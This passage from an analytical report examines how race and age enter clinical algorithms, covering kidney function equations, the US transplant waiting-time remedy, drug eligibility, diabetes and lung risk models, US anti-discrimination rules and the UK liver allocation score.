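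The choice of marker also changes how much the groups' needs appear to differ. The table shows the projected share of US adults with chronic kidney disease.

| Race-free equation | Black adults | Other adults | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 16.3% | 10.3% | 6.1 points |
| Creatinine and cystatin C | 13.9% | 11.0% | 2.9 points |
| Cystatin C alone | 14.2% | 13.3% | 0.9 points |

If a developer trained a model on diagnoses based on creatinine alone, the base-rate gap in the data would be twice as large as with diagnoses based on both markers. Much of the larger gap may therefore come from the test. But Black Americans still have considerable extra need, because they are over three times as likely as White Americans to develop kidney failure.

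According to *CYSTATIN C*, the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine kept the 2009 equation but stopped reporting separate values for Black patients, on the grounds that fewer Black people live in Europe. It also recommended wider use of cystatin C. This keeps the estimates accurate for most Europeans, but it amounts to deleting the multiplier. In the American comparison, deleting the multiplier made estimates for Black participants 7.1 points too low, the largest error for that group. The error might be smaller among Black Europeans if their creatinine differs less from that of other Europeans.

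The European Kidney Function Consortium (EKFC) has also developed race-free equations. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer* notes that its creatinine equation came from a cohort with no Black patients, while a later version for cystatin C included them. In the US survey that An and colleagues analysed, the EKFC creatinine estimate was lower than the cystatin C estimate by 15 points in Black adults and by 6.5 in others. Among the young South Africans, the difference was 6 points for Black participants and about 8 for White ones. Nobody measured GFR directly in the US survey, so these figures cannot show which marker was right, but they suggest that switching to the European equation would not remove the racial gap in American creatinine results.

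### Giving back waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant list, banned race-based equations from July 2022. The ban helped new patients but did not restore the waiting time that others had already lost. From January 2023, the network required every kidney transplant programme to search its list for Black candidates whose scores would have fallen to 20 sooner without the race adjustment. For example, a candidate with an old score of 22 might have scored 19 without it. The programme then had to ask the network to backdate that candidate's waiting time. Poff reports that the network first planned to make this voluntary, but public comments overwhelmingly favoured a requirement.

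In some cases the remedy restores more waiting time than patients lost through the equation alone. Waiting time based on eGFR normally can't start before a patient registers with a transplant programme, but the backdated time can. The network reasoned that an inflated eGFR could delay the referral that leads to registration. Some committee members objected to including patients whose waiting time had started with dialysis, because late referral affects patients of every race. The committees included them anyway, since a high eGFR could have caused the late referral.

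The rules on what evidence programmes may submit are also generous. Many old laboratory reports printed two results, one for African American patients and one for everyone else, and a programme can use the second as proof, as Obayemi and colleagues describe. A 55-year-old Black man with an old score of 23 would have had a second result of 19.8, which is low enough for a credit, though the 2021 equation would have given him about 21. Resolving doubtful cases in favour of people harmed by a policy seems reasonable, but it goes further than correcting a measurement.

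The remedy also depends on recorded race. In *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, Poff (2025) explains that only candidates registered as Black or African American qualify, and proposes that programmes keep written procedures for confirming each candidate's race.

### What happened to transplant rates

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published the main evaluation of this policy in March 2026. They used an interrupted time series, a method that tests whether a rate jumps or changes slope when a policy begins. Their data covered 181,314 transplant candidates between January 2022 and June 2025, of whom 31 per cent were Black. HealthDay (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates received extra waiting time, a median of 1.7 years and about 51,000 years in total.

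When the policy began, the transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings. The change among all other candidates was 0.6 per 1,000, which was not statistically significant. Rates then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings a month in both groups.

In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, attributes the flattening to the policy being a one-time correction for a past wrong, while many patients still face financial and social barriers to getting on the list. This may explain why there was no second jump, but not why the rate fell equally among candidates the policy did not cover, which suggests a cause that affected everyone.

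The policy is a likely cause of the jump, although a before-and-after study cannot rule out other changes in early 2023. In a secondary result reported by HCPLive, transplants from deceased donors increased among Black candidates, but transplants from living donors did not. This pattern is expected if the policy was the cause, because waiting time helps decide who gets a deceased donor's kidney, while living donors usually give to someone they know.

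The study found no fall in the transplant rate among other candidates. If the supply of kidneys had been fixed, 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates would have meant about 2.4 fewer per 1,000 among the others, who outnumber them by more than two to one. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that the overall transplant rate rose during the period, which would have allowed Black candidates to gain without a drop among others. Some people behind a credited candidate on the waiting list still probably waited longer than they otherwise would have, even though their group's rate held steady.

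The credits also missed many people. Fewer than one in three Black candidates received one, and 7,484 of those who did had a transplant by the end of the study. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues followed up all 274 candidates whom the network had flagged as potentially eligible:

| Outcome | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Received extra waiting time | 109 |
| No qualifying laboratory results in the hospital's records | 104 |
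| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Removed from the list | 26 |
| Died | 9 |

The 109 patients gained a median of 1.7 years, and one gained 21 years. But 38 per cent of the 274 patients gained no time because the hospital could not find a suitable old blood test. Some may have had tests at other clinics whose records the hospital could not see. Others may never have been tested, because they learned they had kidney disease only when they needed emergency dialysis. The remedy therefore works best for Black patients who already had regular care. As with diagnoses in the care-management data, people with poor access to doctors have fewer medical records showing their need.

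### Drugs and clinical trials

Lower estimates help patients get on the transplant list, but they can exclude people from treatment that requires good kidney function. If the same 55-year-old man had bladder cancer at an earlier stage of his kidney disease, with a creatinine of 1.4, his estimate as a Black patient would be about 65 under the 2009 equation and about 59 under the 2021 one. Doctors commonly require at least 60 for cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug that can damage the kidneys, so the change would make him ineligible by that standard.

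For other drugs the effect is on the dose. Doctors set the dose of carboplatin, a related drug, with the Calvert formula:

dose in mg = target exposure × (GFR + 25)

With a target exposure of 5 and average body size, his dose would fall about 7 per cent, from 450 to 420 mg. The lower dose could be safer or inadequate, depending on his real GFR.

Costa e Silva and colleagues describe a study in which Casal and colleagues simulated decisions about ten drugs for 340 Black patients from early-stage cancer trials. When they deleted the race multiplier, the number of patients who would be refused a drug or given an adjusted dose rose by 61 to 163 per cent, depending on the drug. For some drugs, up to 18 per cent of patients got a different recommendation. The simulation only deleted the multiplier, which lowers Black patients' kidney function estimates more than the 2021 equation does.

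Butrovich and colleagues then tested the 2021 equation and found that it raised Black patients' odds of being ineligible for cisplatin by 48 per cent and lowered other patients' odds by 27 per cent. Cancer trials often use the same kidney function cut-offs for eligibility, so the new equation could also reduce the number of Black participants.

Neither study measured GFR, so neither can show whether the patients who lost access should have had the drug. If the 2009 equation overestimates GFR by 3.7 points in Black patients, the man with bladder cancer has a real GFR of about 61, and if the 2021 equation underestimates it by 3.6, his real GFR is about 63. Both figures are just above 60, but they rest on group averages, and roughly one estimate in eight is off by more than 30 per cent, so he needs a better test.

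The effect on diabetes drugs appears much smaller. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* (Rungkitwattanakul, Evans and colleagues, 2025) examined 300 Black patients at a clinic in Washington, DC. The share who could not take metformin, the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes, rose from 8.02 to 8.36 per cent, a difference of one person. Among 10,000 simulated patients based on the same clinic, 196 lost eligibility for metformin. In another calculation, 117 could no longer start dapagliflozin or finerenone.

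Those 117 are a small share, but dapagliflozin and finerenone slow kidney disease, so patients with a lower estimate could miss out on a drug that would have delayed their need for a transplant. Most people at the clinic had fairly healthy kidneys, so the effect would probably be larger among patients with advanced disease.

### One estimate for opposite decisions

If a laboratory's estimate is wrong, the direction of the error matters, and no direction is safe for every decision that depends on it.

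| Decision | If the estimate is too high | If the estimate is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose kidney disease (below 60) | The doctor misses the disease | A healthy person gets a diagnosis |
| Start transplant waiting time (20 or below) | The patient's time starts late | The patient moves ahead of others with the same need |
| Give cisplatin (commonly 60 or above) | The drug may harm weak kidneys | The patient loses an effective treatment |

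The 2009 equation overestimated kidney function in Black patients, which delayed their transplants but kept drugs available to them. The 2021 equation underestimates it, which allows earlier transplants but limits access to drugs. Adding a safety margin to the equation doesn't remove this tradeoff, because lowering the estimate to protect a patient from a toxic dose also moves that patient up the transplant list.

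One option is to keep the estimate as accurate as possible and adjust each decision separately. Coots and colleagues therefore want any preference in allocating donor kidneys to be set openly, not built into the equation. The waiting-time credits changed people's places in the queue but not their drug doses, whereas the new equation changed both.

### The dispute over removal

The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up the task force in July 2020. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, it spent ten months comparing the options on six criteria, including accuracy, test availability and the consequences for care. The task force recommended that all US laboratories immediately switch to the 2021 creatinine equation. It based this recommendation mainly on a study by Inker and colleagues, four of whom, including Inker, were members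 of the task force.

Supporters of removal argue that race is a social category and a poor guide to an individual's body, and that sorting patients into "Black" and "non-Black" ignores the variety within each group. They add that the new equation's average errors are small compared with the 30 per cent margin doctors usually accept, and they point to the harm the old equation did. The American Kidney Fund's *New Study Confirms Progress Made in Transplant Equity by Removing Race* (2026) cites the median gain of 1.7 years as proof that the new policies work. But that gain came from the backdating policy, which the network could have combined with a different equation.

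Opponents say that removing race makes the estimates less accurate. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* summarises a study by Hsu and colleagues, who found that leaving race out of creatinine equations produced larger errors, even after accounting for several other things that affect creatinine. Obayemi and colleagues report that some critics saw removal as an unscientific concession to campaigners for racial justice. Casal and colleagues warned that it could lead doctors to undertreat Black patients with cancer.

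The accuracy figures do not clearly settle which equation is better. The 2021 equation is about as far off for Black patients as the 2009 one was, and further off for everyone else. People who think late transplant listing was the worst result of the old errors have a good reason to prefer the new equation, while those who worry more about access to chemotherapy have a reason to prefer the old one or a smaller race multiplier.

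Both sides support using cystatin C. Hsu and colleagues found that including race made no difference to the accuracy of equations based on it, and Inker and colleagues call for faster and cheaper tests so that doctors can use it more often. International guidelines from 2024 advise adding cystatin C when creatinine is unreliable and the result will affect treatment, and measuring GFR directly before giving drugs such as cisplatin and carboplatin.

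Costa e Silva and colleagues suggest considering one of these better tests for Black patients whose estimates are close to a drug's cut-off. That advice still requires a doctor to note the patient's race. Offering a better test to everyone near a cut-off would avoid this, and it would also help thin patients, whose creatinine estimates can be much less accurate.

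## When, if ever, should race be an input to a clinical algorithm?

Doctors have used race-aware models, which take race or ethnicity as an input, to estimate kidney function and to predict heart disease, breast cancer, diabetes and the outcome of childbirth. Critics want race-unaware models instead. Removing race makes diabetes predictions clearly less accurate, though it changes few people's care. In lung tests, race seems to have added almost nothing useful. The case for using race therefore has to be made for each tool, based on what it predicts and what doctors do with the result.

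### The case against

In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2020), Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones documented race adjustments in cardiology, obstetrics, cancer care and several other specialties. They warned that many of the adjusted tools "may direct more attention or resources to white patients" than to minorities. They also wanted doctors to ask whether a plausible causal mechanism explains a racial difference before correcting for it.

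In *From race-based to race-conscious medicine*, Cerdeña, Plaisime and Tsai (2020) went further and argued that doctors should not use race to infer how a patient's body works. Like the supporters of the race-free kidney equation, they see race as a social category. A calculator with a box for race may encourage doctors to think that racial groups differ biologically, and so to pay less attention to causes that could be addressed, such as poverty or polluted air.

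### Manski's reply

The economist Charles Manski thinks that leaving race out would harm patients of every race. Manski (2022), in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, starts from a general result about information. Let x be the facts a doctor already uses, such as age and weight, and let z be race. P_xz is the risk for patients with a given x and z, and P_x is the average risk for everyone with that x. With the screening rule used for diabetes, where a test costs 1 and finding a case is worth r, the best decision for a patient with risk p gains r × p − 1 or nothing, whichever is larger. Then

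average over z of max(0, r × P_xz − 1) ≥ max(0, r × P_x − 1)

A doctor who knows a patient's race can always ignore it, so knowing it can't make the best decisions worse. Suppose 100 people have the same age and weight, and 20 are Asian with a 2 per cent risk of diabetes while 80 are White with a 1 per cent risk. If finding one case is worth 70 tests, testing is worthwhile above a risk of about 1.4 per cent. A race-unaware model uses the average risk of 1.2 per cent and recommends no tests. A race-aware model recommends testing the 20 Asian people, with an expected net benefit worth 0.4 tests per person, or eight tests in total.

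The White patients in this example neither gain nor lose, because neither model would test them. The theorem shows that no group does worse when doctors use accurate race-aware risks, but not that every group is harmed when they don't. It also assumes that the predictions are accurate, doctors try to do what is best for each patient, and one patient's care does not affect another's. The old kidney equation did not meet at least two of these conditions, because its race multiplier was too large and donor kidneys are scarce.

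Manski answers four objections to using race, the first being that race is social, not biological. He replies that this doesn't matter for prediction, and compares race with a family history of breast cancer. Relatives share both genes and surroundings, and doctors use family history without knowing how much each contributes. His reply seems right, but a difference with social causes may vary from place to place. The racial gap in creatinine found in Americans, for example, did not appear among young South Africans. A developer who uses race needs to keep checking the adjustment wherever doctors apply it, starting before they do.

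The second objection is that an algorithm should not use race without a causal mechanism linking it to the outcome. Manski replies that assessing risk requires only a statistical association. That reply works well when a doctor wants to know who already has a disease, but it is weaker when the outcome depends on what doctors do. Suppose obstetricians are quicker to perform caesareans on Black women in labour. A model trained on their records will predict fewer successful vaginal births for Black women. If doctors then use the prediction to discourage Black women from attempting vaginal birth, the records will never show that those women could have succeeded. The developer needs to know why the rates differ before relying on them.

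Manski calls the third objection, that race adjustments worsen health inequities, unfounded if doctors act in their patients' interests, but critics doubt that assumption. Vyas and colleagues' warning also applies to only some tools. Adjusting for race raised Black patients' estimated kidney function and so delayed their transplants, but in diabetes screening it raises minority patients' estimated risk, so more of them get tested.

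Manski accepts that an algorithm can have the wrong target, and quotes advice by Obermeyer and colleagues to examine what an algorithm predicts before examining its inputs. The care-management score shows why this order matters. Care for Black patients cost less than care for equally ill White patients, so a model that predicted cost using race as an input could have given Black patients even lower scores. Adding race makes a model better at predicting its label, which is harmful if the label understates one group's need.

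The last objection is that many patients find the use of race offensive. Manski knows of no research on how many Americans feel this way, or on how many would accept the use of race in return for better care. He considers the fear of misuse understandable, given American history, but thinks letting it stop efforts to improve predictions would be a serious mistake. He wants critics to explain why race differs from the other characteristics doctors use, and why the benefit of omitting it exceeds the harm to care.

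### What race adds to diabetes screening

Coots and colleagues measured the harm of leaving race out of diabetes risk predictions. They compared two models using a national health survey of about 18,000 Americans aged 18 to 70. One model used age and body mass index, and the other added race or ethnicity. The model without race underestimated risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian people and overestimated it for White people. White people with a predicted risk of 2 per cent had an actual risk of just under 1.5 per cent.

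A race-unaware model was still miscalibrated even when it also used sex, waist circumference, family history, depression, income, insurance and access to food, among other things. People who hope to replace race with the conditions it stands for would need to find conditions other than these.

Correcting these large errors with the race-aware model did not improve care much. The average gain was about $1.50 per person if a test costs $100 in money and time. The last column of the table divides each group's average gain by the share of the group whose recommendation changed.

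| Group | Same recommendation from both models | Average gain per person | Average gain per changed recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | $7.70 | about $48 |
| White | 93% | $1.60 | about $23 |
| Hispanic | 96% | 5 cents | about $1 |
| Black | 97% | 4 cents | about $1 |

The gains are small for two reasons. First, a recommendation changes only if the two models put a person on different sides of the 1.5 per cent threshold, so someone whose estimate rises from 5 to 7 per cent gets a test either way. Second, people close to the threshold gain or lose little from being tested. Someone with a 2 per cent risk gains 70 × 0.02 − 1, or 0.4, which is worth $40. At 1.5 per cent, the gain is $5.

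These two effects multiply. If a model's estimates are wrong by at most δ, only people within δ of the threshold can get the wrong recommendation, and each loses at most r × δ. A model with half the error therefore gives wrong recommendations to about half as many people, each of whom loses about half as much, so the total loss falls to roughly a quarter. This is why a large improvement in calibration can have so little effect on patients' welfare. Coots and colleagues expect the same wherever doctors set the threshold at the point of indifference, where benefits and costs are equal.

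If there were only enough tests for half the population, the threshold would be about 6 per cent, and people near it would no longer be indifferent to being tested. Someone with a 6.5 per cent risk would gain $355 from a test. Suppose the race-unaware model underestimates that person's risk and gives the last test to someone whose real risk is 5.5 per cent and who gains $285. The wrongly excluded person loses $355, although the total loss across both people is only $70. Coots and colleagues estimate that, under this kind of rationing, using race would benefit racial minorities about ten times as much as without rationing. This estimate leaves out the losses of other people, who would give up some of the tests that minority patients gained.

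Some people also lose much more than the average. The race-unaware model gives about a million Asian American adults a 1 per cent risk of diabetes. A clinic that followed the model would not test them, though about 2 per cent, or 20,000 people, have the disease. This loss looks trivial when averaged over everyone, but a person whose diabetes is missed can lose their sight or kidney function.

Still, an average gain of $1.50 is small enough for other considerations to outweigh it. Someone with a 5 per cent risk of diabetes gains $250 from a test. If the question about race led one such person in every 170 people to avoid screening, the loss would cancel the gain. Nobody seems to have measured whether that happens. Coots and colleagues conclude that if there are important reasons to avoid race, such as loss of trust, the clinical benefits may not justify using it. Their argument is persuasive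 for Black and Hispanic patients, who gain almost nothing, but less so for Asian Americans, one in six of whom would get a different recommendation.

### When the other inputs are less reliable for one group

Race can also improve a prediction for reasons unrelated to biology. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, studied colorectal cancer risk in about 78,000 adults in the southern United States. Family history of the disease is an important warning sign, but records of it are less reliable for Black patients, and it predicted cancer less well for them. Adding race to a model improved its predictions. The model without race had underestimated Black participants' risk, so the model with race placed more of them in the high-risk group, which could improve their access to screening.

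In a hypothetical population of 10,000 Black and 10,000 White patients, 2,000 in each group have a close relative who had the cancer. Their own risk of the cancer is 4 per cent, and everyone else's is 1 per cent. Doctors have recorded family histories for all the White patients but only half of the Black patients.

| Patients with no recorded family history | Number | Future cancers | Real risk |
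|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8,000 | 80 | 1.0% |
| Black | 9,000 | 120 | 1.3% |
| Together | 17,000 | 200 | 1.2% |

A race-unaware model gives all 17,000 patients the same risk of 1.2 per cent, which is too high for the White patients and too low for the Black patients. A race-aware model predicts the correct average risk for each group, even though the two groups are equally likely to develop cancer. Here, the "causal mechanism" that Vyas and colleagues asked for lies in how the records are kept.

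Race is a crude remedy for this problem. The race-aware model predicts the same 1.3 per cent risk for 1,000 Black patients whose real risk is 4 per cent and 8,000 whose real risk is 1 per cent. Asking every patient carefully about their relatives would be much better than adjusting for race, because it would distinguish these groups. But it may not always be possible, since some patients cannot report a parent's cancer that no doctor had the chance to diagnose. In the meantime, a model without race would underestimate Black patients' risk.

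### Removing race from birth, lung and heart calculators

Several specialties have already removed race from their calculators, with quite different results.

The birth calculator estimates a woman's chance of giving birth vaginally after a caesarean. The original version, which Grobman and colleagues published in 2007, lowered the estimate for Black and Hispanic women. For a 30-year-old with a BMI of 30 and no earlier vaginal birth, whose caesarean was for a reason unlikely to recur, its formula gives a 69 per cent chance of success if she is White and 53 per cent if she is Black or Hispanic. A lower figure could lead her doctor to recommend another caesarean.

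A newer calculator for predicting the success of vaginal birth after cesarean omits race. *Reassessing race-based clinical prediction tools*, an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports that the calculator has excellent calibration and distinguishes successful from unsuccessful attempts about as well as the old one. Black and Hispanic women therefore receive higher estimates of success, with no obvious loss of overall accuracy. But if success rates still differ by race among otherwise similar women, the new estimates will be too high for some groups and too low for others.

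Changing the calculator may also have little effect on what doctors do. A New York coalition of hospitals set out to remove race from several tools. DiMe reports that those working on the birth calculator found that their doctors hardly used it, but that race still often influenced the doctors' advice to women about labour. In response, the coalition encouraged doctors to make the decision jointly with each woman and to be conscious of how race might affect their advice.

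Lung tests compare how much air a patient can breathe out with the amount an equation predicts for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Older equations predicted less for Black people. Suppose an equation predicts 4 litres for a White man and 3.5 for a Black man of the same age and height, and both breathe out 3.1. The White man is at 78 per cent of the predicted level and seems to have a problem, but the Black man is at 89 per cent and seems healthy. *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, a brief from the US health policy organisation KFF, warns that these adjustments for race can hide disease in Black patients and make it harder for them to get treatment or disability benefits.

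Diao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations*, estimated that a race-neutral equation would increase the number of Black Americans classified as having one broad type of lung impairment by 141 per cent and reduce the number of White Americans classified as having it by 69 per cent. Yearly disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about half a billion for White veterans. The equation would also give Black patients lower results, which could disqualify some of them from jobs such as firefighting.

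The researchers also found that the equations' results predicted breathing symptoms, use of health care and death almost equally well. Race helped to predict the average lung volume of healthy people in each group, but not who was ill. Manski's own standard is that an input should predict the outcome that matters, and by that standard there is no reason to keep race. If polluted air or poverty had reduced the lung volume of many apparently healthy Black people, the old equation would have treated that damage as normal.

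The heart equations are harder to assess. American doctors had used separate equations for Black and White patients since 2013 to estimate the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke, but the American Heart Association's replacement, PREVENT, has no race input. *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2024) estimated that switching to PREVENT under the existing treatment thresholds would reduce the number of adults receiving or qualifying for statins by 14.3 million and for blood pressure drugs by 2.6 million. This could lead to about 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years. A larger share of Black adults than of White adults would lose eligibility.

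Most of that fall probably has little to do with race. PREVENT also uses newer data and additional inputs, and it gives lower risks to about half of all adults because the old equations tended to overestimate risk. Many of the people who would lose their prescriptions could expect little benefit from the drugs. Guideline writers could lower the thresholds to restore treatment for those who would benefit most. To find the effect of race alone, researchers would have to fit the new equation to the same data with and without race, as they did for kidney function.

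KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have abandoned race-based tools. Carrying out these decisions can be slow. According to DiMe, five of the eight institutions in the New York coalition that chose to change their lung tests were still planning the change in 2024. CHCF, a health foundation in California, says the process is slow because doctors, software vendors, specialty societies and insurers each control part of it, and none can make the change alone. It also warns that new AI tools could build in the old adjustments and spread them further.

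### What US law requires

Two federal rules affect whether a hospital can use race in an algorithm, and they favour different answers. The first comes from section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued regulations under this section, including 45 CFR 92.210 on "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, a law firm's summary, explains that the term covers paper flowcharts as well as software.

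*Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, reproduced by CustomsMobile, forbids hospitals and other covered organisations from discriminating through such tools. They have a continuing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure race or another protected attribute. They must also make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. The text does not ban race as an input. A hospital could comply by checking that a race-aware diabetes model was accurate for every group and led to better decisions.

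The duty to search depends on a tool's inputs, so it can miss a tool whose bias comes from its label, as the care-management score's did. A hospital would have had to identify that score because it used age and sex, but the duty might not cover a similar score based only on past bills. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to such a score, though it's unclear whether an unintended racial disparity would violate it.

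The second rule adds to that uncertainty. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money. HHS's Title VI regulations had long covered disparate impact, where a practice unintentionally disadvantages a group. On 23 July 2026 HHS announced that it was ending liability for disparate impact, effective immediately. It argued that the old provisions went beyond the statute and encouraged organisations to balance numbers by race. It will still consider statistical disparities, along with other facts, as evidence of intentional discrimination.

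*HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, from LeadingAge, an association of non-profit aged-care providers, lists the removed provisions. The old rules banned criteria with a discriminatory effect and required organisations to remedy the effects of their past discrimination. They also let organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately. A hospital that wanted to favour an underserved group openly has therefore lost one possible legal defence. Patients have lost less, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI, but until July they could ask HHS to act on their behalf.

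The 2024 rule on decision support tools, section 92.210, is still in force. A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulations in October 2025, but HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) shows that those parts concerned gender identity and did not include section 92.210. LeadingAge says the July change applies only to Title VI. A hospital must therefore still look for tools that use race and try to prevent discrimination from their use.

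What counts as racial discrimination under section 1557 is less clear. Its regulations adopt many of their specific prohibitions on racial discrimination by referring to the Title VI regulations. If the Title VI regulations no longer ban discriminatory effects, that part of the section 1557 regulations probably does not either. Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI*, an opinion article, argues that section 1557 itself adopted a disparate-impact standard, and that HHS could not repeal it by changing a different rule. A brief from CHLPI (2025), a health law centre at Harvard, notes that the Supreme Court has not decided whether section 1557 allows disparate-impact claims.

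Enforcement is equally uncertain. Hospitals had to comply with 92.210 by 1 May 2025. Around that time, the American College of Radiology (ACR) reported that HHS had taken down several of its online compliance resources and was reorganising, which made HHS's intentions less clear. HHS still uses section 1557 in cases about race. In September 2026, HHS (2026) announced that Duke's medical school had violated section 1557 and Title VI in its admissions. That case did not involve a clinical algorithm, but it suggests that HHS is now more likely to object when an organisation uses race than when a race-neutral practice produces unequal results.

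Separate thresholds that equalise selection rates between races would probably be the hardest policy for a hospital to defend, since the department says it does not want hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". Using race to estimate risk more accurately, with one threshold for everyone, should be easier to defend, but it still treats two otherwise identical patients differently because of their race. A hospital's lawyers may well advise removing race from every model to be safe. That would probably do little harm in lung tests, but in diabetes screening it would mean that some Asian Americans with undetected disease never get a test.

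## When may an algorithm count a patient's age?

Almost every clinical risk model uses age, and this causes much less controversy than using race. Age helps predict who will fall ill and how much a patient would gain from treatment, and data can test these predictions. Some people think age should also count for a moral reason, which data can't test. If a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old need the same donor liver, they would give it to the 30-year-old because that patient has had less of a life so far.

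The UK's system for allocating livers shows how these uses of age can conflict. Its designers wanted each liver to go to the patient whose life it would extend the most, but younger patients waited much longer than older ones.

### Age and the risk of heart disease

Age dominates predictions of heart attack and stroke over the next ten years. The 2013 US equation for White men gives a ten-year risk of about 8.8 per cent for a 65-year-old non-smoker without diabetes who has ideal cholesterol (170 in total, including 50 of the protective HDL kind) and a systolic blood pressure of 110. That is above the 7.5 per cent at which guidelines advise doctors to consider statins. A 40-year-old non-smoker with high cholesterol (240, with HDL of 40) and a blood pressure of 140 has a risk of only about 2.6 per cent.

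This ranking makes sense when judged by benefit over the next ten years. If statins prevent a quarter of these events, giving statins to 1,000 men similar to the 65-year-old would prevent about 22 events, compared with six or seven among 1,000 men similar to the 40-year-old.

Lifetime risk can differ greatly from ten-year risk. Using data from the Framingham Heart Study, Lloyd-Jones and colleagues (2006) estimated that 50-year-old men with at least two major risk factors had a 69 per cent lifetime risk of cardiovascular disease, compared with 5 per cent for men with ideal risk-factor levels. A ten-year forecast misses most of this risk, and damage to the arteries builds up over decades. Because statins are cheap, guidelines can fix this fairly easily by recommending that doctors consider lifetime risk in younger patients. This takes nothing away from older patients, whereas giving a donor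 liver to one patient means another has to wait.

### How the UK liver score works

*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes how, before 2018, each transplant centre received livers from its own area and allocated them according to its patients' estimated need. The public body NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) then introduced a single national ranking for most adults.

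The British Liver Trust, a charity, explains that NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) considered three goals. A liver could go to the sickest patient, to the one who would live longest after the operation, or to the one who would gain the most life from it. NHSBT chose the third, which corresponds to defining need as capacity to benefit. According to NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a working group recommended this goal in 2014 after looking for the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined.

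Allen and colleagues used registry data to build one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. The Transplant Benefit Score is the difference between their predictions over five years:

score = ∫₀⁵ [S_with(t) − S_without(t)] dt

Here S_with(t) is the patient's chance of being alive t years from now with the liver on offer, and S_without(t) is the chance without a transplant. The integral gives the extra time the patient can expect to live within the next five years, which researchers usually report in days. The calculation uses 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor, including their ages. The patient with the highest score gets the offer.

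Children and emergencies have separate arrangements, as do livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped. Those livers go to a nearby centre, where doctors choose the patient. They made up about a quarter of transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years.

### What the five-year limit does

Suppose we knew exactly how long two patients, aged 30 and 65, would live with and without a transplant. The 30-year-old would live one year without it and 40 years with it. The 65-year-old would live six months without it and 15 years with it.

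| Years counted | Gain for the 30-year-old | Gain for the 65-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 15 | 14 | 14.5 |
| No limit | 39 | 14.5 |

With the five-year limit on the forecast, the 65-year-old gets the liver. Without a limit, the 30-year-old would gain 24.5 more years than the 65-year-old. The order changes only once the limit exceeds 15.5 years, putting the 30-year-old first.

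Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, blame this limit for the bias against younger patients. They point out that the developers chose five years because they had data for that long, and that a patient group had objected in 2015, before the scheme began. This is label bias, as with the care-management score, because the algorithm predicts five-year survival but its stated purpose is to save as many years of life as possible.

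The limit also makes the score mainly a measure of urgency, or how soon each patient would die without a transplant. About 85 per cent of patients survive five years after a transplant, so almost everyone can expect to live about four and a half of those years with a new liver.

Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, pointed out one problem with those predictions. The model predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without cancer. As a result, cancer patients rarely got livers through the score in its first three years, and NHSBT updated it in 2022.

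Some of the same researchers then studied age by applying the score to the records of 1,808 patients from Scotland's liver transplant unit. The older and younger patients were equally ill according to standard measures based on blood tests.

| Median prediction | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Survival with a transplant, within five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
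| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Three-quarters of the older patients scored at least 1,116 and three-quarters of the younger ones scored 1,095 or less, so the groups' scores barely overlapped. Many younger patients needed very severe disease to get an offer. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were, though that probably goes too far. Some older patients could have got an offer before they were ill enough to join the waiting list.

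Nearly all of the gap comes from the predictions about life without a transplant, which differ by 598 days. If older people die that much sooner than younger people with the same blood results, their age is good evidence that they need a liver urgently. But the researchers warn that the waiting-list data may be biased. For example, if doctors used to give livers quickly to the sickest young patients, the data would not show how soon those patients would have died without a transplant.

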